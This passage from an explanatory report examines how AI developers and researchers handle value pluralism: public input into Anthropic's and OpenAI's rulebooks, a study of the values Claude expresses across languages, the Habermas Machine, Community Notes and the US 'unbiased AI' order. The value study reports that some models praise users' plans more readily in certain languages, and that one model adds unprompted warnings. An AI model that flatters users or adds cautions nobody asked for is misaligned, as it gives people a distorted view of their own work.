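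5. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. They merged statements that overlapped and reworded each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that".

Step 3 involved some judgement. For example, the researchers removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. An AI agent with email access could now do so, and the same proposal would have to be judged on its merits.

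The score in step 4, called group-aware consensus, is the share of one group that agrees with a statement multiplied by the share of the other group that agrees. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was 0.723. If the two groups agreed with a statement at equal rates, about 85% of each had to agree, because 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723. If 95% of the larger group agreed but only 60% of the smaller group did, about 83% of all participants would support the statement, but its score of 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 would be too low for inclusion.

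No statement could pass without the agreement of about 72% of each group, so the formula is stricter than *Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests when it describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. If members of a small faith make up 5% of each group, and all of them object to a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90 and passes easily.

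The formula also excludes statements on which the groups disagree. If one group wants a chatbot to discuss offensive ideas freely and the other wants it to hold back, the constitution will contain neither view. The result resembles the overlapping consensus that Gabriel took from Rawls, and has the same weakness of giving little guidance on the questions that divide people.

Participants agreed on most statements. Huang and colleagues measured division on a scale from 0, when everyone votes the same way, to 1, when votes split evenly. The median statement scored 0.25, equivalent to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5% with nobody passing. Some of this agreement is probably due to how general the statements were. It is easier to agree that an AI should be respectful than on what a respectful answer about abortion would contain.

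### How the public's constitution differed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, with principles such as "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". It also asked for clear, concise answers and for responses adapted to people with disabilities. More than half of its principles described what the model should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

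To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the other training data. Any systematic difference between the models must therefore come from the constitutions.

| Test | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
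| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The two ratings come from people who talked to both models at once and picked the reply they preferred. The difference in helpfulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and corresponds to people choosing the model trained on Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time.

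The model trained on the public's constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories tested. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the constitution's emphasis on accessibility. But there was only one training run for each constitution, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement a second run would reproduce.

When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's constitution explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public's model declined more often to give a view on political opinion questions, so its answers matched those of Americans slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal.

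This result doesn't necessarily show that consulting the public achieved little, because the test measured distributional pluralism, or how closely a model's answers match a population's. The participants had asked for something closer to Overton pluralism, with balanced information that reflects all sides. A model that declines to pick a side will do badly on a multiple-choice opinion poll, even if it would explain the sides well in conversation. But declining alone does not provide the balanced information the participants asked for.

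Huang and colleagues did not decide what should happen when principles conflict, and left the trade-offs to the model. Suppose a man asks for an honest opinion of a bad poem he has written for his wife. "Choose the response that is most friendly" favours one reply, and the principle about objectivity favours another. A thousand people had endorsed principles like these separately, but the researchers had not asked them which should take priority.

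The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. The model tended to agree with the public's principles when the researchers quoted them, but a model can endorse a principle without following it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow any specific principle.

### OpenAI's rankings and the Model Spec

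OpenAI published the first version of its rulebook, the Model Spec, in 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, February 2025) announced a major revision that reinforced the company's commitment to letting people "explore, debate, and create with AI without arbitrary restrictions". Six months later, the company reported how the public's views compared with its rules.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people who lived in 19 countries and came originally from more than 50. Roughly a third lived in the United States. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 chatbot requests to which people might reasonably want different replies. For each request, they ranked four replies and explained their ranking, in their native language if they preferred. Three replies represented different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.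 Participants also scored a set of criteria for judging the replies and wrote some of their own.

The participants did not review the Model Spec itself, so OpenAI compared their views with it indirectly, by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

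The 80% figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If it counts how often a person and the ranker put two replies in the same order, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledged that the ranker's earlier training had included data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may reflect what the ranker had already learned about people's tastes. OpenAI could have estimated how much by having the ranker order the replies without the Spec and checking how far the agreement fell.

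OpenAI then used two methods to look for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. In one, a reasoning model analysed the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether the ranker agreed with people more often when it used that wording. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, which a reasoning model checked against the participants' written explanations. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how much participants would value recognising an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But the automated method would be easier to expand, because a researcher cannot read the responses of a million people.

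### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally and decided which to accept. It said that changes to higher-ranking rules in the Spec were less likely to be accepted. The company's firm limits rank above any rules that developers or users can alter. The reviewers also considered safety policy, product plans and risks that the survey could not reveal.

One change that OpenAI adopted mainly clarified its existing rule on political persuasion. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the results by the consultancy OwnYourAI, the old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new wording allowed political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and added that this applied to any topic, including a specific politician, party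 or campaign.

OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share also wanted it to write erotica for consenting adults. This fitted OpenAI's stated intentions, but the company postponed it to do more research and product work on safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports the same decisions and notes that OpenAI kept final authority.

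Both decisions are defensible. Someone who ranks four replies to one request has no reason to think about the effects of a campaign sending a million personalised messages. OpenAI pointed out that participants judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety or the danger of emotional dependence. But it could have put those risks to the participants and asked them to reconsider. As it was, they could influence the rules mainly where they wanted something close to what the company already intended.

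OpenAI itself listed further limits. The sample was small compared with the world's population, and participants had to read English, which excluded most of the people whose views are hardest for an American company to learn. Participants could not raise problems that OpenAI had overlooked, because it chose the requests. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. It also worried that a process with many automated steps might seem less legitimate because people would find it hard to follow.

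OpenAI also did not resolve disagreements among participants. It focused on preferences they shared and accepted that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". It suggested that future work might define several defaults, each reflecting a different set of values. That would be a form of steerable pluralism, though someone would still have to decide which sets of values to offer and which one new users would get first.

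The two exercises gave their participants influence at different points:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | 1,002 American adults | About 1,000 readers of English in 19 countries |
| What participants did | Wrote rules and voted on them | Ranked replies and explained why |
| Who worded the rules | Participants, with light editing by researchers | Researchers and a reasoning model |
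| Who chose the rules | A voting formula with a cut-off | OpenAI's internal review |
| Treatment of disagreement | Left out statements that either group disliked | Concentrated on shared preferences |
| Result | A model trained for comparison | Changes to the rulebook for ChatGPT |

The Americans had more control over an experiment than OpenAI's participants had over rules that would affect a widely used product. In both cases the company designed the procedure, which Kasirzadeh objects to on grounds of legitimacy.

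It would be hard to combine the advantages of voting on rules and ranking replies. People can vote on a sentence such as "AI should be respectful" without knowing what a model will do with it. Those who rank replies see exactly what they are approving, but they don't know which general rule someone will infer from their rankings. A more complete process would show participants the replies that a proposed rule produces and let them revise the rule.

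### What the rulebooks now ask for

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document very different from the list of principles in the 2023 experiment. It describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, the circumstances in which Claude works, and the reasons for what Anthropic wants. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest revision of the Spec in October 2026. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

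The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, described the Spec's values as rules of action, in contrast to the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. He thought the revision had widened the gap. He regretted that OpenAI had removed sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, which the company classed as guidance on style. He also complained that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. This criticism matters for value pluralism because the five values often conflict, and a list does not settle which should prevail.

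**Contested questions.** Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new Spec the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. This combines an even-handed default with steerable pluralism on request. The model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear. Most of these rules are defaults that users and developers can change.

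Claude's constitution depends more on judgement. Under the January 2026 text, Claude should offer balanced information where reasonable people disagree, and generally not volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic hopes Claude will apply good values to each situation, and does not try to list every value that might matter in a conversation. This fits the view that no formula can rank plural values, but it makes Claude's behaviour harder to predict from the document.

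**User autonomy.** OpenAI doesn't want the model to follow instructions so literally that it ignores what the user is trying to achieve, or to decide privately what she "really" wants and act on that. Mowshowitz quotes the example of an angry email that a user may later regret sending. The model can raise that possibility and help her think it over, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has made. He summarises the policy as warning people about a foolish choice and then letting them make it.

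This partly meets Chang's request because it returns the choice to the user. But if the model intervenes too often, for example by questioning every blunt email, it will push people towards its own standard of good manners, even though they can ignore it. Similarly, Claude's constitution says Claude should lean towards respecting a person's choice when a legal activity would endanger only her.

**Memory.** Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new part of the Spec, "consider context carefully", covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what people want. KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, sets out the main rules:

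- The model should not use or mention something "merely because it is available", and should consider whether the information may be out of date or unsuitable for the audience.
- It should not turn a single request into a lasting preference unless the user says so.
- It should distinguish between what the user said and what it inferred about her.
- An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction at the same level of authority or higher.
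- If a user asks how the model used what it knows about her, it should answer fully and correctly.

In one of the Spec's examples, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant. The model may use this when it advises her privately, but must not reveal it in a message it drafts to her colleagues. In another, an agent that pays bills automatically must check with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed.

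These rules protect individual expression. If a woman once asked for a formal letter, the model should not make all her later letters formal, and she should be able to change her mind without having to correct an old note about herself. But the rules describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company admits that the models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution.

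### The values Claude expresses in practice

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's values across models and languages*, a study of how Claude behaves with real users. It covers 309,815 conversations in which people asked for something with no single right answer, such as advice about a new job. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three Claude models and the 20 languages most common on Claude's website.

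An earlier Anthropic study had identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies, and the researchers grouped these into 339 broader ones. A Claude model marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. The researchers then looked for values that tended to appear together and summarised them as four scales:

- Deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against risk and harm.
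- Warmth or rigour: encouraging the person, or insisting on accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining fully, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: stressing uncertainty, or producing a confident, polished result.

The researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so that the results would reflect what Claude contributed rather than what users wanted. The models still differed. The numbers below show how far each model's average was from the average over all conversations, in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual conversations vary.

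| Model | Main leanings | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Warmth 0.17, deference 0.14, brevity 0.14 | Affirms users' ideas, jokes, comforts |
| Opus 4.6 | Rigour 0.10, deference 0.09, brevity 0.08 | Gets to the point, keeps to the request |
| Opus 4.7 | Caution 0.24, depth 0.23 | Challenges false assumptions, warns of risks unprompted |

These differences are small. On the first scale, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 are 0.14 + 0.24 = 0.38 standard deviations apart. If conversations with each model follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were identical. One user might never notice, but over millions of conversations, choosing a different model changes how often people hear a warning and how often they hear that their idea is good.

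Claude's responses also varied by language. It leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and praised people's work more often. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it was more likely to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence. It was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

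The values Claude expresses vary between languages in ways Anthropic says it "didn't deliberately choose", and Anthropic does not know the cause. It has much more training data in some languages than in others, and the data may also differ in kind, for instance by including more professional writing in one language. The constitution names values such as warmth, caution and honesty, but does not specify how they should vary between languages.

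Some variation between languages may be welcome. Leibo and colleagues' account of appropriateness implies that the same criticism can be polite in one setting and rude in another, so identical wording everywhere would impose one culture's manners on the rest. That would justify a gentler tone in Hindi, but not telling Hindi speakers less about what is wrong with their plans. The study cannot separate differences in tone from differences in content, and it did not survey speakers of either language about what they wanted. Speakers of one language also don't all share the same conversational norms, since people in Cairo, Casablanca and Paris may all write to Claude in Arabic.

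The study also has technical limits. Its four scales capture only about 15% of the variation that remained after the adjustments, so they miss most of what distinguishes one conversation from another. The Decoder, a technology news site, points out that Claude Sonnet 4.6, which assigned the labels, belongs to the model family under study. If it detects warmth more readily in Arabic than in Russian, some of the difference between the languages will come from the labelling. Anthropic tested for this bias but could not fully rule it out.

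Even with perfect labels, the study would not measure whether models follow the constitution. Anthropic wants both warmth and rigour, so a model that leans towards either may be following the document. The study does show that a constitution leaves a good deal unspecified, and that training settles those matters in ways the constitution's writers may discover only later.

### What a published rulebook reveals about one answer

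Written rules are most informative when they are specific. Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for a leaflet opposing a new road, and it writes one. She then asks for a version that plays on one particular neighbour's fears, and it refuses. The wording on political content that OpenAI adopted in 2025 accounts for both responses. She can see from it that the refusal is probably a policy rather than a malfunction, and she can argue with the policy. OpenAI says one purpose of the Spec is to give people outside the company a reference point for understanding and criticising its approach.

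Suppose she asks for an opinion of her plan to open a café and gets a warm reply that mentions only one weakness. The model may have put care before candour, followed an instruction from the company whose app she is using, or responded to a stored note that she recently lost her job. It may also just be warmer in her language. She can learn from the written rules that the developer wanted an honest assessment, which gives her grounds for complaint if she did not get one, but she cannot learn from them which of these causes produced the reply.

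She could not work out the right reply from the rulebook either. OpenAI's own exercise illustrates the difficulty, because the company needed a model to decide how the Spec applied to four replies, and warned that the ranking could depend on which model it used. It gave the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", which readers could apply in different ways. Razeghi's point about principles applies here in practice, since two people can agree with the same rule and expect different answers.

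Testing a model over many conversations can show whether it tends to behave as its rulebook describes. Anthropic's study of values and companies' tests of political bias partly do this. Such tests are useful to auditors, who want to know how the model generally behaves. But a finding that Claude is warmer in Hindi does not show that language made one reply to one woman warmer. Finding that out would require changing one input at a time, as in the earlier example of the two job offers. Users can rarely do this fully, because they cannot see or remove the instructions a company has given the model.

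Better rulebooks could close part of the gap. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have had little independent guidance on writing them, and identify eight open problems. A developer could publish the hard cases its staff disagreed on, with the answer they settled on for each and the reason. That would help readers predict what a model will do when two values conflict, and would address Mowshowitz's complaint about examples that are too easy.

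The Spec's rule about memory instead requires the model to explain how it used information about a user. KIberblick suggests testing this by asking the model why it personalised an answer. If the woman with the café asks, the model should mention the note about her job if the note affected its reply. To check that the explanation is faithful, she would still have to delete the note and ask again.

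## The Habermas Machine: drafting statements that opposed people accept

Anthropic's public constitution left out the statements that its two groups of participants disagreed on. Another approach is to write a new statement that both sides might accept. Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, which takes the written opinions of a small group of people who disagree and drafts a statement on the group's behalf. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree.

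Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The participants never spoke to each other. The system works like a "caucus" mediator, who meets each party privately before proposing something to all of them.

### How the system drafts a statement

One of the study's questions was whether to lower the voting age to 16. Suppose three people in a group of five oppose this and two support it.

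1. Each person has five minutes to write her opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length in the study was 65 words.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate group statements. The researchers had trained it on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model uses each person's opinion to predict how she would rank the 16 candidates. It is a reward model, but it scores the candidates separately for each person.
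4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the five predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's initial statement.
6. Each person writes a critique of that statement. One of the two supporters might object that it ignores 16-year-olds who pay tax.
7. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the participants rank again. Finally, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

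The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

The Schulze method compares options in pairs. An option that beats every other one by a majority wins, and if none does, the method compares the strength of chains of majorities. The result can differ from that of the Borda count, which chose the pantry in the earlier food charity example. The Schulze method would choose the shelter, because it beats each rival by three votes to two.

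The researchers chose the Schulze method so that near-copies of a statement would not split the vote, but it does not protect minorities. If the three opponents of voting at 16 all preferred a one-sided draft, that draft would win. The two supporters need the first model to write fairer drafts and at least one opponent to prefer them.

### Comparison with human mediators

The researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a generous bonus for statements their group preferred. Without a critique stage, the other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

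A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the human mediators' statements. The panel saw no reliable difference in how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's advantage therefore seems to come from better writing rather than better representation of the group. The mediators were not professionals, so a skilled mediator might have done better than either. Tessler and colleagues think the machine's speed matters more than the size of its advantage, because it takes seconds and a person takes several minutes.

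In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply liked a text more after working on it, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank two kinds of revision, one that used the critiques and one that ignored them. The groups gave higher rankings to the revisions that used their critiques.

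### Whether groups became less divided

The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group who agreed with a position minus the percentage who disagreed. For a group of five, a 3–2 split scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100. After using the machine, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. Since one person changing sides adds 40 points, this equals one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

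Reading other people's opinions does not explain the change, because agreement did not rise among another 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. When people preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, agreement rose about as much as it did with the machine's statements. This suggests that a good common statement increases agreement, whether a person or the machine writes it.

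A pluralist need not see this convergence as an improvement. If the question of votes at 16 involves a real conflict of values, a group that ends up split 4–1 does not necessarily understand it better than one split 3–2. Tessler and colleagues accept that several views may remain after deliberation, and say people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair.

### Minority views and critiques

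To measure how much the machine's statements favoured each side, the researchers used software to place every text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29% of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. After the critiques, that weight rose to 0.36, slightly more than the minority's share of the group.

The participants themselves, however, moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

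The measure shows which side a text favours, but not whose reasons it contains. A statement could fall at 0.64 without mentioning the 16-year-olds who pay tax. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the minority's influence was found only on average across the experiments, and looks for a voting rule that would guarantee it in each group.

If critics get more weight, a participant who likes the initial statement may also benefit from pretending to dislike it. In a later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere and that some may learn to manipulate it.

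### The citizens' assembly

Most of the participants came from an online recruitment site. For a final test, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps to run citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, and every group discussed the same nine questions. Opinion across the groups shifted in a consistent direction on five of them:

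| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is good for the first two shifts and weaker for the other three. Views on Brexit did not change at all.

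The language model's own political leanings could have caused the shifts. The researchers found no significant link between how far the statements leaned towards a position and how many people moved towards it, though their test could have missed a small effect. All the groups used the machine, so the assembly cannot show whether an ordinary discussion would have moved people just as far. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and the system does not check facts, so if participants are misinformed, their statement may be inaccurate.

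### The bridging algorithm of Community Notes

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, also looks for text that opposed people accept, but human volunteers write it. They add short notes that correct or give context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A bridging algorithm then selects the notes the public sees, favoring those approved by people who usually disagree. Approval from both sides is also one possible definition of political neutrality. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, reports that Meta uses a bridging algorithm too.

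Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after the feature's original title, set out the formula. In words, it is:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The algorithm estimates every term from these ratings alone, with no data on the raters' politics. Raters who judge the same notes alike get similar viewpoint numbers. A note becomes public if its helpfulness term is at least 0.40.

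Suppose that the overall average is 0.5, all raters have a leniency of 0, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Two notes might then look like this:

| | Helpfulness | Viewpoint | Predicted rating from +1 raters | Predicted rating from −1 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided note | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Bridging note | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1 |

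If 90 of the 100 people who rate the one-sided note are +1 raters, 90% will call it helpful. That was enough under the rule in force until February 2022, which required 84%. Under the new rule the note stays hidden, because its viewpoint explains its ratings completely and its helpfulness term is 0. The real algorithm also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily in the helpfulness term as in the viewpoint terms. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only if people with different viewpoints like it.

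Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter, now X, tested how notes affected readers. In one survey, people who saw notes chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the old rule, the figure was 22%. In a later survey, the figure for bridging was 26%.

The change may have affected the volunteers too. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the months before and after it. Raters became less clearly divided into two camps, but the share of their interactions that was negative rose from 0.32 to 0.39. Other changes on the platform at the time could have contributed to both results.

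### What bridging leaves unpublished

The Habermas Machine always produces a statement, whereas Community Notes usually shows nothing. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) analysed 212.9 million ratings and found that X had published only 10.85% of the notes with enough ratings to study. The rate was 27% for notes about scams but below 7% for notes about immigration or about Israel and Gaza. Bridging therefore publishes the smallest share of notes on the most divisive subjects. It is also slow. Bertani and colleagues cite findings that notes appear an average of 26 hours after the post, although half of a post's reposts come within about six hours.

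Another problem is that the formula gives each person a single viewpoint number, while Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters disagree along at least two dimensions. One looks like left against right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those least divisive on the second dimension and 11.7% of those most divisive.

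Some of these notes may have been poor, so this does not prove that X should have published more of them. But somebody has to decide which disagreements a note must bridge. Even fewer notes will appear if each must bridge both, but if either is enough, a note could appear even if everyone who distrusts health agencies rejects it.

Organised groups can also interfere with how notes are rated. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note unhelpful. The note had been public, but it lost its "helpful" status after about a day.

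### Whether agreement depends on vagueness

All five people in the voting-age group might endorse "Young people deserve a voice, and any change needs care" without settling what the voting age should be. The outside panel rated the machine's statements as more informative than the human mediators', which is some evidence that they weren't this vague. But those groups had at most five members, and Tessler and colleagues concede in their later paper that seeking endorsement from a large group might produce short, bland statements.

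They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all 1,000 residents. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their table's points had disappeared. This would make vagueness easier to notice but might not prevent it.

They also argue that common ground can include an agreed account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". Such an account would be closer to Overton pluralism than a compromise is. However, the system is designed to produce statements that people endorse, so it will describe a disagreement only when people like such statements. A useful test would be to ask supporters and opponents separately what a statement commits the government to do. If their answers differ, the wording has hidden the conflict.

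### Individual voices in a single text

In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had first written. They may have learned something or given up their own words for a more polished text, and the study's results are consistent with either explanation.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a philosophical argument by Volpe that seeking consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus. It also reports a criticism by Oleart and Palomo Hernández that such technical solutions take the politics out of public decisions.

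Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can reflect a wide range of opinions, and that writing in private frees people from social pressure. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and almost never felt pushed towards a view. The researchers accept that people who never meet miss the chance to build trust and empathy. A post on the Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* blog similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

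One alternative is to use AI to help people reflect before a discussion, then let them speak for themselves. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some first talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their own views without steering them. Their discussions scored modestly higher for quality, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with people who had not reflected first and 0.27 compared with people who had reflected alone. The benefit was greatest in groups that disagreed.

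*Habermolt* (2026) instead delegates deliberation to AI representatives, because people have limited time to read, write and return to a discussion. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle with AI agents, each starting from one person's answer. In the fairest comparisons, the agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. The gap may differ for moral questions, because a logic puzzle has a right answer. But representatives that agree too easily would hide the disagreements that a pluralist wants to preserve.

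### Whether participants can see why a draft won

Participants in the Habermas Machine vote on the drafts they see, but the system has already chosen those drafts from a larger set using predicted votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers participants' preferences at this stage instead of asking for them. A participant does not see the rejected drafts or the rankings predicted for her. If the model predicts her preferences incorrectly, she may never learn that it discarded a draft she would have liked. In their later paper, Tessler and colleagues warn that such errors may be more common for people who write in non-standard English.

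They propose showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes. Together with the vote count, this would faithfully explain why one draft beat another, much like the group rankings on the food charity's screen. It would not explain why the model predicted those rankings, or why the first model wrote those 16 drafts.

Researchers also disagree about how much the simulated election contributes. Tessler and colleagues removed parts of the system and report that the election was the main source of the high endorsement. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reran the method with a small open model and scored how poorly a statement fit the worst-served participant. The score was 15.54 with one candidate statement and 15.55 with 50, so choosing among more candidates did not help. But language models calculated that score, whereas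 the original result came from people's ratings.

Community Notes is much more open to inspection than the Habermas Machine. X publishes the algorithm's code and releases all notes, ratings and contributor data daily. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reproduced the platform's rankings from the official code and almost five years of data. Andreou and Sirivianos needed the public ratings to find the second line of disagreement. DeepMind has also released the Habermas Machine's questions and the human feedback behind it. The release helps researchers but not a participant who wants to know why her group's draft won.

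With full access, a writer whose note was rejected could run the code and learn that the note's helpfulness term was 0.31 when it needed 0.40. This would faithfully explain X's decision, but it would not tell her what to change or whether the people who disliked her note had good reasons.

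## The US government's demand for ideologically neutral AI

The US government wants language models whose text does not favour one political side, and has made this a condition of its contracts with AI vendors. Executive Order 14319, which President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Neither the order nor the later guidance includes a test for neutrality. Researchers have proposed several tests, which can favour different answers to the same question.

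### The two principles

The order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) begins by requiring truth-seeking. When a user asks for facts or analysis, the model must answer truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

The other principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can easily find out about them.

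Under this exception, vendors can meet the order's neutrality requirement by being open about a model's ideological judgements, for example by disclosing its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user types anything. Disclosing specifications also counts, so a published rulebook such as OpenAI's Model Spec would probably help. On a generous reading, a vendor could sell a slanted model if it declared the slant, though that is hard to reconcile with the order's demand for neutral tools.

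### What vendors have to disclose

The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued guidance in December 2025. Its director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model:

1. An acceptable use policy, which lists appropriate and inappropriate uses.
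2. Model, system or data cards, which summarise the training, the known risks and the test scores.
3. Resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides.
4. A way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

If its planned use calls for it, an agency may ask for more information, such as system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, any changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

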